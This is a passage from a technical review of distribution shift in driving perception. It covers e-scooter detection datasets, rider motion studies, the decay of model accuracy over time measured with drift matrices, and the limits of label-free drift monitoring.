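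For *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) recorded the streets, pavements and cycle paths of Gothenburg, Sweden, between July 2024 and June 2025 while riding an e-scooter, cycling and walking. They chose frames for varied scenes and a reasonable balance of categories. A model generated bounding boxes, and three annotators corrected them. The dataset has 8,706 images from 1,984 scenes, with 17,032 pedestrians, 5,091 e-scooter riders, 4,772 cyclists, 4,289 stationary bicycles and 3,682 stationary e-scooters.

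The labelling rules suit motion prediction well because the category depends on how the person is travelling. A rider and scooter count as one object, even while the rider waits at a traffic light. Someone pushing a scooter counts as a pedestrian plus a stationary scooter.

Rasch and Pai took three existing detectors, YOLO11, Faster R-CNN and RF-DETR, and trained each further on 80% of the scenes, using another 10% for validation and the last 10% for testing. Without the split by scene, nearly identical pictures of the same rider could end up in both the training and test data. They scored the detectors by average precision. For each category, one ranks the detector's boxes by confidence, works down the list, and averages the share of correct boxes over different levels of recall (the share of real objects found so far). A score of 1 means that the detector found every object before raising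 any false alarm. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one sufficiently, and the published scores average over ten overlap requirements, from lenient to very strict. A score of 0.889 therefore doesn't mean that the detector found 89% of riders, and it isn't directly comparable with the 74% from Indianapolis.

RF-DETR did best, averaging 0.726 over the five categories, ahead of YOLO11 (0.687) and Faster R-CNN (0.580). Its scores by category and by object size in the image were as follows:

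| Category | Small | Medium | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooter rider | 0.499 | 0.816 | 0.950 | 0.889 |
| Cyclist | 0.332 | 0.725 | 0.932 | 0.813 |
| Stationary e-scooter | 0.226 | 0.583 | 0.879 | 0.702 |
| Pedestrian | 0.438 | 0.673 | 0.869 | 0.629 |
| Stationary bicycle | 0.233 | 0.411 | 0.818 | 0.597 |

All three detectors scored higher on e-scooter riders than on any other category. RF-DETR scored 0.26 higher on riders than on pedestrians, but much of that gap comes from size, because the dataset contains many small pedestrians in the background. Within each size group, the gap shrinks to between 0.06 and 0.14. Riders may also be easier to label consistently. When the three annotators independently labelled the same 258 images, their agreement on categories was 0.94 for e-scooter riders and 0.81 for pedestrians, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

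Once trained on about 5,000 labelled e-scooter riders, ordinary detectors handle the new category at least as well as the old ones. The difficulty is the delay before those labels exist. Rental scooters appeared in 2017, the Indianapolis data in 2021 and MicroVision in 2026. Companies with their own fleets can move faster, but they also have to notice the new vehicle, find examples and pay for labels.

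MicroVision covers one city, mostly in daylight and good weather. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which around 40% of e-scooter injuries happened at night, so the scores are least informative about conditions in which many people get hurt. When mounted on a handlebar, the camera was at most 1.5 metres above the ground, and it was often on paths that cars cannot enter, so a car's camera would have a different view. Scooter riders make up 19% of the road users in the dataset, surely far more than on most streets, and false alarms would make up a larger share of rider detections where riders are rarer. The test scenes come from the same twelve months as the training scenes, so they cannot show how well the detectors will work on the scooters of 2028.

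Rasch and Pai also drew no boxes around mopeds or large delivery cargo cycles, because these were rare and would have unbalanced the data. They left out monowheels and counted tricycles as bicycles. If an omitted vehicle remains in the training images, the detector learns to treat that kind of vehicle as background. The dataset fills the gap for e-scooters, but if cargo cycles became common in a city, a detector trained on this data would be in much the same position there as YOLOv3 was in Indianapolis, or a slightly worse one.

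Broader categories are a possible safeguard. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) lists the categories in Argoverse 2, a newer driving dataset, which include "wheeled device" and "wheeled rider" as well as "wheelchair" and "stroller". A future wheeled vehicle with a standing rider could fit into one of the broader categories without any change to the detector's outputs. But one label may then cover vehicles with quite different speeds, so part of the original problem remains for the motion predictor.

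### How scooter riders move

Evidence on movement comes mainly from naturalistic studies, in which researchers record people in real traffic. *Risk Assessment and Mitigation of E-Scooter Crashes with Naturalistic Driving Data* (Prabu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) came from the same Indianapolis project as the detection test. The team recorded 35 hours of driving from an instrumented car and 7.5 hours of riding from an instrumented scooter, then reconstructed both vehicles' paths in each encounter.

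In the 203 encounters that Prabu and colleagues analysed from the car, riders' typical speed averaged 3.8 m/s (8.5 mph), with a maximum of 9.0 m/s. In the 182 encounters recorded from the scooter, the average was 4.8 m/s and the maximum 10.6 m/s. The researchers suggest that riders were faster in the second set because more of that data comes from stretches between junctions. Both averages are a little below the 5 m/s in the earlier example and far above walking pace.

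The range of scooter speeds matters as much as the average. In 3 seconds, a rider at 3.8 m/s covers 11 metres and a rider at 9 m/s covers 27. Classifying someone as a scooter rider avoids the worst mistake, treating them as a pedestrian, but a predictor still needs the rider's measured speed to make a useful forecast.

Prabu and colleagues also recorded the routes and found that in 73% of the encounters from the car, the rider and the car travelled on parallel paths, usually in the same direction. In the rest, the rider crossed the car's path, more often from the left (17% of all encounters) than from the right (9%). To find potential conflicts, the team projected both paths forward in a straight line at constant speed and checked whether the rider and the car would reach the same point within three seconds of each other. This was true of 26% of the encounters. In these, the car was going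 almost twice as fast as in the others (18 mph against 9.5), but riders were no faster, at about 8.5 mph. The shortest time to collision averaged 3.8 seconds and in one case fell to just under 1 second, so a forecast of the next few seconds covers most of the time in which the car could still react.

A predictor cannot simply treat scooter riders as cyclists either. Kegalle, Hettiachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out! E-scooter Coming Through!*, asked 23 people to ride a fixed route twice on rental scooters, with eye-tracking glasses, cameras and a bike computer. The route included a path shared with pedestrians, a cycle lane and a road. Riders went fastest and changed speed least often in the cycle lane, but the speed cap on rental scooters made it hard to keep up with faster cyclists. Riders also found it hard to signal turns, because they risked losing control when they took a hand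 off the handlebar.

A raised arm is a good clue that a cyclist is about to turn. Scooter riders give this signal less often, so a model that has learned to rely on it will get less warning of their turns. The turn indicators on newer German scooters should provide a clue, but it looks different from a raised arm.

Kegalle and colleagues also review earlier comparisons of scooters and bicycles. In one, scooter riders wove through pedestrians more than cyclists did. In another, scooters were easier to manoeuvre than bicycles but needed more distance to brake. If a predictor uses a bicycle's braking distance for a scooter, its forecast will put the braking rider too far back.

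Some of these differences depend on local rules. Italy limits e-scooters to 20 km/h and Austria to 25 km/h, according to the same review. In 3 seconds, a rider at the Austrian limit travels about 4 metres farther than one at the Italian limit. Experience may also matter. Kegalle and colleagues show one participant who kept a steadier speed and turned more smoothly on the second lap. This is only one rider, but if the pattern is common, people will ride differently in a city's first scooter season than they do two years later, and a predictor trained on data from the first season will be slightly out of date even if the scooters are the same.

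None of these studies measured the error of an older motion predictor on recorded scooter riders. The evidence that such predictors went wrong is indirect. The detector often labeled riders as persons, and the measured difference in speed between riders and pedestrians makes large errors likely when a predictor relies on that label. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* describes a way to get better evidence. It reconstructs recorded encounters between cars and scooters in the CARLA driving simulator and varies the rider's motion, so that developers can observe how a driving system responds. According to the paper, few traffic datasets include e-scooters, and most of those are for detecting riders or predicting their intentions.

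### Detectors that take words as input

Open-vocabulary detectors may make fixed lists of categories unnecessary. They learn from huge collections of captioned images and look for whatever a developer describes in words, so a developer can add a category by typing "person riding an e-scooter". A review of camera-based detection, *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), reports that one such model, Grounding DINO, has identified wheelchair users, and that another, YOLO-World, can detect new types of road user without retraining.

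Current general-purpose AI models can easily identify an e-scooter in a clear photograph. Street recordings are harder because the objects are often small and most frames contain nothing of interest.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, tested how well pretrained models find rare things in driving images. It combined 423,798 images from eleven datasets, including KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes. Annotators went through every image and marked examples of 90 rare categories. Eight pretrained models then ranked the test images by how well they matched a description of each category. A ranking that puts all the relevant images first has an average precision of 100%.

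The best model scored 4.4% on the category "Cityscooter", and Grounding DINO scored 0.3%. The category presumably includes stand-up scooters with and without motors, since several source datasets are older than rental e-scooters. The best scores for other small vehicles were 15% for Segways, 5.7% for wheelchairs and 4.9% for skateboards. Traffic cones, which are common and look much alike, reached 61%.

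These scores look worse than they are. Suppose that 100 of the roughly 79,000 test images show a scooter, and that a model flags 90 of those and 1% of the rest. Only about 10% of the flagged images would contain a scooter. Ranking whole images is also a different task from drawing boxes around objects. Still, a car faces the same imbalance, since it records hours of frames without the rare object, and a detector that reported scooters that weren't there in 1% of those frames would be a nuisance.

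Embacher and colleagues found that small object size is a major reason the models fail. BLIP2, one of the models, had an average precision over all categories of 13.5% on the largest third of objects and 1.5% on the smallest third. The best model overall accepts high-resolution images and retains information about where things are in them. The wording of the prompt also matters, at least for Grounding DINO. Given the word "rollator" (a wheeled walking frame), it missed the rollator in one image and marked a car instead. It did better with the sentence "A person walking with their rollator." Training BLIP2 further on the team's own annotations raised its average precision over all categories from 9.1% to 12.1%.

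These models can fail on images from an unfamiliar type of camera, even when the category is familiar. In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) tested twelve open-vocabulary models on images from fisheye cameras at junctions in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The models had to find 1,179 pedestrians and 81 cyclists. The best model found 27% of them, and 34% of its detections were correct. Three models found none. Since the models surely knew both words, the likely cause is covariate shift from the distorted view.

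Bogdoll and colleagues nevertheless used the models to choose frames for labelling. They ran five together, kept only detections made by at least three, and selected frames that contained several people. This removed more than 99% of the recordings. People then labelled 100 of the remaining frames, and the team trained a small conventional detector on the enlarged dataset. Open-vocabulary models can thus save annotators much of the searching even when they make too many mistakes to be used for driving. Waymo also had to search its own recordings for scooter examples.

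More encouragingly, *VLM-3D* (2025), which builds on a model trained on images and text, reports that it locates objects well even when their categories were absent from its training labels. *Open-Vocabulary BEV Segmentation with 3D-Aware Geometric Constraints* (2026) follows a standard procedure for such tests, in which researchers remove the labels for trucks, buses and motorcycles and then treat these as novel. But models that have learned from captioned web images have almost certainly seen plenty of buses. The procedure therefore measures whether a model can do without driving labels for a familiar object, and gives little evidence of how it would handle a vehicle that nobody had photographed when the model was trained.

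By that standard, the Indianapolis test is still unusually informative, because YOLOv3 was trained on images collected before rental e-scooters existed. Open-vocabulary models can recognize e-scooters because their training data includes captioned pictures taken after 2017, but that data also has a cut-off date. The name of the next new type of vehicle will not be in those captions, so developers will have to learn about it elsewhere before they can type its name.

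### Doing without categories

Another approach is to detect objects without classifying them. Lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, receives reflections from most solid objects. A program can use these reflections to build an occupancy map, which divides the space around the car into cells and marks the ones that contain something. If the car stays out of those cells, it will not hit a scooter rider, even if the software cannot identify the rider.

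This argument is strong for obstacles directly ahead, and it would have applied to many of the riders YOLOv3 missed, provided they were close enough for the lidar to register. Picking out an unfamiliar object is harder than registering that a cell is full. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) trains a detector to mark any object without saying what kind it is, and describes this task as previously unexplored in 3D. One of its tests, on indoor scenes, uses ten common categories for training and treats 36 others as new. Its outdoor test uses KITTI, a dataset that predates rental scooters.

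The most recent test, *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), uses 52 driving scenes recorded on real streets in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions. Some scenes contain objects outside the known categories, and the systems under test had to mark the parts of the 3D scene that belong to them. *DriveOSS* concludes that such objects "remain a major challenge for current 3D perception systems". A system can fail this test and still detect that something is in the way, so the result is stronger evidence against claims that 3D sensors already recognise novelty than against emergency braking.

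Lidar alone is also weak at telling categories of objects apart. *FOMO-3D* (2026) shows a motorway scene in which a lidar-only detector labels a vehicle as a cyclist. Combining lidar with pretrained image models corrected most of the errors in that scene.

The larger limitation is that an occupancy map describes the present, while the planner needs a prediction of the next few seconds. Tracking occupied cells over time gives their speed, which is nearly enough to predict the motion of a rider going steadily, whether or not the system has classified the rider.

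An object's category matters more when its current motion is a poor guide to what it will do next. A scooter rider who starts to brake will need more room to stop than a cyclist, and one who is about to turn may give no signal. A rider waiting at the kerb and a parked scooter are both stationary, so the system can't use their speed to predict which one will move. The car still has to distinguish between them, because if the planner allowed for sudden movement from every narrow object at the roadside, the car would make very slow progress in a city full of parked scooters.

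## How quickly models lose accuracy as conditions change

To measure how quickly a model becomes out of date, researchers test it on data from a series of later periods. A single before-and-after comparison, such as the test of YOLOv3 on scooter riders, can show that a model is out of date but not how quickly it became so. Most of the evidence comes from traffic counts, texts and photographs, because these often carry dates going back years or decades.

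### Four patterns of change

Researchers usually distinguish sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring change. Let P_old and P_new be the distributions before and after a change, and let q_t be the share of cases at time t that follow the new one:

P_t = (1 − q_t) × P_old + q_t × P_new

In a sudden change, q jumps from 0 to 1, as it did when Germany legalised e-scooters. Sudden changes can also be local. *Incorporating Long-term Data in Training Short-term Traffic Prediction Model* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a new supermarket, which changes traffic in its own district but has little effect elsewhere.

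In a gradual change, q rises slowly while the old and new patterns exist side by side. For example, some people keep walking to the station while others start to ride a scooter. An incremental change doesn't fit the formula because the pattern itself moves in small steps, as when a rental company replaces its scooters every spring with slightly faster ones. In a recurring change, such as the evening rush hour or the absence of scooter riders in winter, q rises and then falls, so old data become useful again.

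The harm done by a loss of accuracy depends on when the loss happens. Suppose a model's accuracy is 12 percentage points lower in December than it was a year earlier. If it lost all 12 points on 1 January, the average loss over the year was 12 points. If it lost one point at the start of each month, the average was 6.5, and if it lost all 12 on 1 December, the average was 1. A team that tests its model only in December gets the same result in all three cases.

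### Change caused by the system itself

Sometimes the deployed model causes the data to change. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, point out that attackers can often test malicious files on the classifier currently in use. The files that arrive in the next period therefore depend on the current classifier.

Road users could have a similar effect without meaning any harm. If pedestrians learn that driverless taxis always brake for them, some may step off the kerb where they would have waited for a human driver. A motion predictor trained on recordings of ordinary traffic would still forecast that they will wait. This would be concept shift, and it might well be strongest in cities with the most driverless cars.

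To measure this effect, developers need recordings of people around cars that use the new model, because the people in old recordings were reacting to the cars of the time.

### The temporal drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measure ageing with a temporal drift matrix. They divide dated examples into periods, train a model f_i on everything up to the end of period i, and test it on period j. The score goes into row i and column j:

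M_ij = performance of f_i on data from period j

Each cell on the diagonal (i = j) contains a model's score on held-out examples from the last period that its training data covers. Cells to the right of the diagonal contain scores on later periods, and cells to the left contain scores on earlier ones.

The following matrix gives invented accuracy figures in percent. Models lose 3 points for every year after their training data ends. Every model also scores 8 points lower in 2023, perhaps because of long roadworks.

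| Training data up to | Test on 2021 | Test on 2022 | Test on 2023 | Test on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90 | 87 | 76 | 81 |
| 2022 | 90 | 90 | 79 | 84 |
| 2023 | 90 | 90 | 82 | 87 |
| 2024 | 90 | 90 | 82 | 90 |

The 2021 model scored 90% on 2021 data and 76% on 2023 data, but a team could not tell from these two scores alone how much of the 14-point loss was due to the model's age. Even a model with training data up to 2023 scored only 82% on 2023 data, so 8 points of the loss came from the more difficult year and 6 from the old training data. On 2024 data, the 2021 model's score rose to 81%, but it was 9 points behind a newly trained model, the largest gap so far.

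Holzinger and Colletti summarise each matrix by its decay, the average of the diagonal minus the average of the cells to its right. Here the decay is 88 − 82.3, or 5.7 points. If we compare each cell to the right of the diagonal with the diagonal cell in the same column, the average gap is 5 points. The decay is larger because the difficult year accounts for two of the six cells to the right of the diagonal but only one of the four on it. If the first year were difficult and the later ones easy, the decay could be negative even though the models were ageing.

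Comparisons within a column also mix the effect of newer data with the effect of more data, because a model trained up to 2023 has seen both newer and more data than one trained up to 2021. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, therefore train each model on one period only, with the same number of examples each time. They also ask separately whether a fixed model gets worse over time and whether newer training data would give better results.

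A model's score can rise over time even as its training data go out of date, if the later test data are easier. Agarwal and Nenkova trained models to find the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. They scored them by F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are right. One model, based on RoBERTa, a network pretrained on large amounts of text, was trained on tweets from 2014. It scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019, so the 2019 tweets must have been easier. A model trained on 2018 tweets scored 80.0 on the same 2019 tweets, so using newer training data raised the score by about 2 points.

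Agarwal and Nenkova warn that Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, after which tweets were longer and contained more names as a result. But this can't fully explain the jump, because the 2014 model scored only 67.8 on tweets from 2018.

### Portraits, reviews and abstracts

Holzinger and Colletti filled drift matrices for three collections:

- 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, taken between 1905 and 2013, which models classify as male or female
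- 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, for which models predict the star rating
- titles and abstracts posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2000 and 2025, which models sort into seven subjects.

They compared about 20 models on each collection and averaged the results over three or five training runs.

For the portraits, twelve models were trained only on the yearbooks. They included perceptrons, which treat an image as a plain list of numbers, and convolutional networks, which detect small patterns anywhere in the picture. The other nine were frozen pretrained encoders, which are large networks already trained on huge image collections. The team left them unchanged and trained only a final layer. The table gives four of the 21 results. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, compares each model's loss of accuracy with its lead over guessing, which would be right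 half the time.

| Model | Accuracy on last training year | Accuracy on later years | Decay in points | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 14 | 32% |
| Small perceptron | 69% | 62% | 7 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen encoder) | 80% | 71% | 9 | 31% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen encoder) | 66% | 58% | 8 | 50% |

The models that were most accurate on data from their own period lost accuracy fastest. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the features the models use. In a convolutional network trained on data up to 1970, the pixels that most influenced the answer formed two compact spots at the eyes, while in a perceptron they were spread over the whole picture, including the background. Fine details separate the two groups very well within one period, but they are the first to become unreliable when hairstyles, clothing and image quality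 change. The frozen encoders, which rely on coarser features, lost 8 to 10 points.

The large convolutional network was still the most accurate of all 21 models on later years, although the encoders' accuracy decayed more slowly. The network had also started with a larger lead over guessing. It lost about a third of that lead, while the encoders lost between 31% and 50% of theirs. By this measure, the encoders were no more stable than the convolutional networks.

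The ranking also depends on the starting year. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 17. Eighteen of the 21 models trained up to 1978 did better on later years than on 1978 itself. Like 2023 in the invented matrix, 1978 was evidently a difficult year, perhaps because young men and women wore their hair more alike then.

On the Amazon reviews, the measure is the squared error of the predicted rating, with each star rating weighted equally. The models that read a review word by word had some of the lowest errors on the period they were trained on, but they lost accuracy fastest. In one of them, the error rose from 0.68 to 0.80. A simpler network that ignores word order was steadier but still less accurate, with its error rising from 0.77 to 0.84. Among models trained only on the first half of 2014, however, the simpler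 ones had the lower average error on later reviews, 0.99 compared with 1.10 for the word-by-word models.

Model design made little difference on the abstracts. Nearly all models scored above 95 on their own period, on a scale where guessing gives 50, and most lost about 3 points. Holzinger and Colletti explain that the pretrained text representation behind every model already encoded a paper's topic, so no design could gain much from features specific to one period.

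The comparison does not fully separate the effect of a model's design from that of its size, because on the portraits the smallest perceptron and convolutional network lost less accuracy over time than their larger versions. Wild-Time, a 2022 collection of timestamped datasets cited by Holzinger and Colletti, had already reported a marked loss of accuracy on yearbook portraits after 1970 and a loss of roughly 20% on a related task with arXiv papers. Special training methods did little to reduce these losses.

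### Road traffic over months and decades

Traffic forecasting is closer to motion prediction, because the model extrapolates from recent measurements. In *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026) assembled up to 27 years of vehicle counts from road sensors in nine districts of California. In one district, the number of sensors grew from 1,266 in 2002 to 4,110 in 2025. The models received an hour of counts in five-minute steps and forecast the next hour. Their average errors in that district, over 24 yearly tests, were as follows.

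| Method | Average error (vehicles per sensor in five minutes) |
|---|---|
| Model fitted on 2002 and left unchanged | 42.1 |
| No model, repeat the last count | 27.7 |
| Model fitted from scratch every year | 22.1 |
| Previous year's model, trained further every year | 21.4 |

The unchanged model did worse than repeating the last count. It also had the largest error of the seven methods that Yin and colleagues ran in all nine districts.

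These figures probably exaggerate the effect of age. Only 16% of the possible test values from 2002 were usable, so the model may have had poor data to learn from. In another district, where the unchanged model was also less accurate than simply repeating the last count, the first year had just six sensors. An average over all years does not show how much of the error was there from the start.

The growth of the network is only one cause of the loss of accuracy. *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (2024) tested models on the same Californian sensors in a later year and still found a significant loss. In two districts, Yin and colleagues also compared training on the growing network with training on a fixed set of sensors. The choice changed the error on long-established sensors by less than 1%.

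*Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a more specific explanation. The researchers trained 13 models on part of one year, then tested them on the end of the same period and on the same dates in a later year. One model, STID, learns a code for each location, which can store what is typical there. They also tested a plain perceptron, which is STID without these codes. The average errors below are in each dataset's own units.

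| Data | With location codes, same year → later year | Without location codes, same year → later year |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow, California | 14.3 → 36.8 (+158%) | 16.1 → 16.2 (+1%) |
| Traffic speed, New York | 4.65 → 6.19 (+33%) | 5.26 → 4.47 (−15%) |
| Pedestrians, Zurich | 27.9 → 38.5 (+38%) | 33.4 → 36.4 (+9%) |
| Taxi trips, Chicago | 13.7 → 19.7 (+44%) | 16.5 → 22.2 (+35%) |
| Shared-bike trips, Chicago | 1.30 → 1.91 (+47%) | 1.37 → 1.92 (+40%) |
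| Calls to city services, New York | 2.09 → 2.61 (+25%) | 2.19 → 2.69 (+23%) |

The codes improved forecasts on all six datasets in the training year. In the later year, they made forecasts worse on the first three datasets and had little effect on those for bikes and service calls. A code that stands for "busy at five o'clock" helps until traffic at that sensor changes. Wang and colleagues limited the damage by randomly switching off parts of the codes during training. On the traffic-flow data, this cut the root mean squared error in the later year from 54 to 24, but raised it by about 3 in the training year.

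The tests on speed, pedestrians and service calls compare 2019 with 2020, so their results include the effects of the pandemic. The model without codes forecast New York's traffic speeds better in May 2020 than in May 2019, presumably because speeds vary less on emptier roads, but the model with codes forecast them worse. Testing only one model would have suggested that the pandemic made forecasting easier or harder, depending on the model. The largest loss of accuracy in the table, on Californian traffic flow, comes from data recorded before the pandemic.

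Training on old data can also make forecasts less accurate. Huang and colleagues forecast taxi and shared-bike trips in New York for July 2023 with five models, each trained on the latest 12, 24, 48 or 96 months of data. For taxis, four of the five models had their largest average error when trained on all 96 months. For bikes, four of the five did best with 48 months. But the differences were small. One model's taxi forecasts were off by 7.28 trips per district and hour with 48 months of data and by 7.38 with 96. The study also tested only one month, which may not have been typical.

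### Traffic lights in unfamiliar traffic

A shift in traffic can reduce the performance of a program that controls traffic lights more than that of one that only forecasts, because a controller's bad decisions lengthen the queues it must clear next. Taschin and colleagues studied controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones keep queues short. They simulated a junction under five traffic patterns and compared controllers trained for each pattern with one trained for different traffic.

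In four of the five patterns, average travel times were longer with the controller trained on different traffic than with the one trained specially for that pattern, by 7%, 10%, 12% and 66%. The largest increase was in a pattern with 30% more traffic overall, where the average trip took 245 seconds instead of 147. With MetaLight, a controller designed to adapt to new traffic within minutes, the average trip there took 153 seconds, but in another pattern trips took 22% longer with MetaLight than with the specially trained controller.

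Taschin and colleagues measured the distance between training and test traffic with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_train(i) × log(P_train(i) / P_test(i))

P(i) is the share of vehicles that make movement i, such as a left turn from the north. Travel times tended to get longer as D increased. But D uses only shares, so it is zero if the number of vehicles making each movement grows by 30%, even though the queues get longer.

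The team also simulated the morning, midday and evening peaks at a junction in Orem, Utah, using vehicle counts from the site. Training a controller on a different peak lengthened evening trips in one experiment but not in another. In the first, trips took 102 seconds with a controller trained on the morning peak and 87 seconds with one trained on the evening peak. In the second, they took 85 seconds with a controller trained on the midday peak and 89 seconds with the evening controller. Since these peaks recur every day, developers can include all three in the training data.

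### Models that hold up

Some text models lose little over much longer periods. Agarwal and Nenkova trained a model based on RoBERTa to recognise negative Amazon reviews, using reviews from 2001 to 2003. Its F1 score was 69.9 on reviews from the next three years and 73.9 on those from 2016 to 2018. Performance did fall when they used the same approach to sort New York Times articles by section. A model trained on articles from 1987 to 1989 scored 84.2 on those from the following three years and 78.2 on those from 2002 to 2004.

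The review model had not deteriorated, but newer training data would still have improved it. A model trained on reviews from 2013 to 2015 scored 78.9 on the last period, 5 points higher than the older model.

Liu and Ritter (2023), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, tested more than 20 models that find names in news articles. All the models were trained on labelled news from 1996, and the tests used comparable articles from December 1996 and December 2020. Over those 24 years, the change in F1 ranged from a loss of 20% to a gain of 1%. F1 did not fall for the largest versions of RoBERTa and T5, another pretrained network.

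Only the labels in these models were from 1996. Their pretraining text ran to about 2019, so it covered many people and organisations that did not exist or were unknown in 1996. Liu and Ritter trace most of the lost accuracy in other models to pretraining text that was too old for the test. Agarwal and Nenkova's results are consistent with this. When they trained a network without pretraining to find names in tweets, its score fell from 21.8 to 10.1 over four years. These results suggest that a model can manage with old labels if it has learned from recent unlabelled text, but they do not show that it can do without new data altogether.

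A malware classifier's detection rate can fall within months and later partly recover. Bošanský and colleagues tested classifiers on Windows programs collected by the antivirus company Avast between July and December 2019, setting each to raise false alarms on about 0.1% of harmless files. By October, classifiers trained in July and early August detected only 60–75% of malware in some weeks, while those trained in September detected more than 95%. In one week in late November, even the old classifiers detected over 80% without retraining, perhaps because more of that week's malware was of familiar types.

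Bošanský and colleagues trained a reference classifier that also received samples from the test period, much like the diagonal cell of a drift matrix, to distinguish the effect of an ageing model from that of a test period that was hard to classify. On a public dataset from 2018, a classifier retrained every month was about 5 percentage points behind the reference in the first test months and over 12 points behind in October. The gap was small on the Avast files, where the classifier was retrained every week.

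### Why rates do not carry over

*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) compared eight text tasks using the pretrained model GPT-2. The researchers kept the test period fixed and varied the age of the training data, so that differences in difficulty between test periods could not be mistaken for the effect of older training data. Over five years, F1 fell by between 1 point, for predicting restaurant ratings, and 40 points, for recognising a politician's party from a tweet.

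The rate also depends on the task, even when the text comes from the same kind of source. For news articles, Luu and colleagues found a loss of 5.5 points per time step when the task was to name the publisher, but only 1 point when it was to identify how an article framed its subject. The same model can also lose accuracy at different rates on different data. DeBERTa-v3, a frozen encoder, was the steadiest of the models that Holzinger and Colletti tested on Amazon reviews, but on the abstracts it lost 6.5 points, about twice as much as most others.

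The most important factor seems to be whether the features a model relies on keep their meaning. "Delicious" is a good sign in a restaurant review in any year, while the topics that distinguish political parties change with the news. How often each label occurs can also change. In the tweets collected by Luu and colleagues, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 it was the other way round. Pretraining on recent data slows the loss of accuracy if the data covers the new cases. Attackers speed up the loss because they profit from the classifier's mistakes.

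In a driving system, the motion predictor will therefore probably lose accuracy faster than the detector. A predictor that has learned where people ride scooters in one city, or how long they wait for a car to pass, resembles the traffic model with location codes. None of these studies followed a driving system over successive years, so applying their rates to one would be guesswork. Developers would have to fill in a drift matrix from their own dated recordings, with separate scores for scooter riders.

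## Detecting a shift, with and without new labels

A drift matrix requires labelled examples from every period, including the latest, but a team with a deployed system usually has plenty of recent inputs and few recent labels. The team can still run a drift monitor, a statistical procedure that tracks a deployed model's inputs, outputs or errors and raises an alarm when they change. However, even the best monitor can't detect some changes without labels.

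### Two worlds with the same inputs

A hypothetical motion predictor receives a single snapshot of each pedestrian near a crossing. In 40% of the snapshots the person is standing at the kerb, and in the other 60% they are walking along the pavement. The model predicts that people at the kerb will wait and that the others will keep walking.

In world A, 10% of the people at the kerb step into the road within 3 seconds. In world B, pedestrians have learned that driverless taxis always brake, and 70% do. The walkers keep walking in both worlds. The model is therefore wrong in 4% of all cases in world A and 28% in world B.

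The two worlds have the same P(x) and differ only in P(y|x). A monitor that receives nothing but the snapshots calculates some number T(x₁, …, xₙ) from them and raises an alarm when T passes a limit. Since the snapshots have the same probabilities in both worlds, so does T, and

P_A(alarm) = P_B(alarm)

If developers set the limit so that the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks in world A, it will raise an alarm in only 5% of weeks in world B, where the model fails seven times as often. Collecting more snapshots does not help. Monitoring the model's forecasts, confidence or internal activations does not help either, because the model calculates all of these from x.

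Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution and the new P(x), it is impossible to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new cases unless further assumptions determine the new P(y|x). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise notes that more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(x) but give no information about which of the possible P(y|x) is the true one.

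Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proved a similar limit for monitors that pool a model's uncertainty over many cases, and tested it on small photographs. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. The pooled score reached 0.955 when noise, blur and similar faults degraded the photographs, but was exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that pure concept shift changed none of its label-free measures in any test period. These two null results follow from the tests' design, so they confirm that the software works as intended but add little to the proof.

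Sanderink points out that the limit applies only if the whole distribution of inputs stays fixed, including how they occur together. If people in world B also began to arrive at the kerb in groups, individual snapshots could look the same as before, but a monitor that compared neighbouring snapshots could detect the change.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Developers who can assume either covariate shift or label shift can estimate a model's error on new data by reweighting old labelled examples, provided those examples cover the new cases. But they cannot tell from the inputs alone which assumption is true, and the estimate can depend heavily on which one they choose.

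The earlier example of a camera that records pedestrians and cyclists shows how the same change in inputs can accompany different error rates. Suppose a model's only input is whether a shape is blurred, and it always answers "pedestrian". At first 10% of road users are cyclists, so its error is 10%. Then the share of blurred shapes rises from 16% to 18.7%. If the cause is covariate shift, such as a dirtier lens, a quarter of blurred shapes are still cyclists, and the model's error is 10.5%. If the cause is a new cycle lane that doubles the share of cyclists, the error is 20%, even though the inputs are the same. Garg and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

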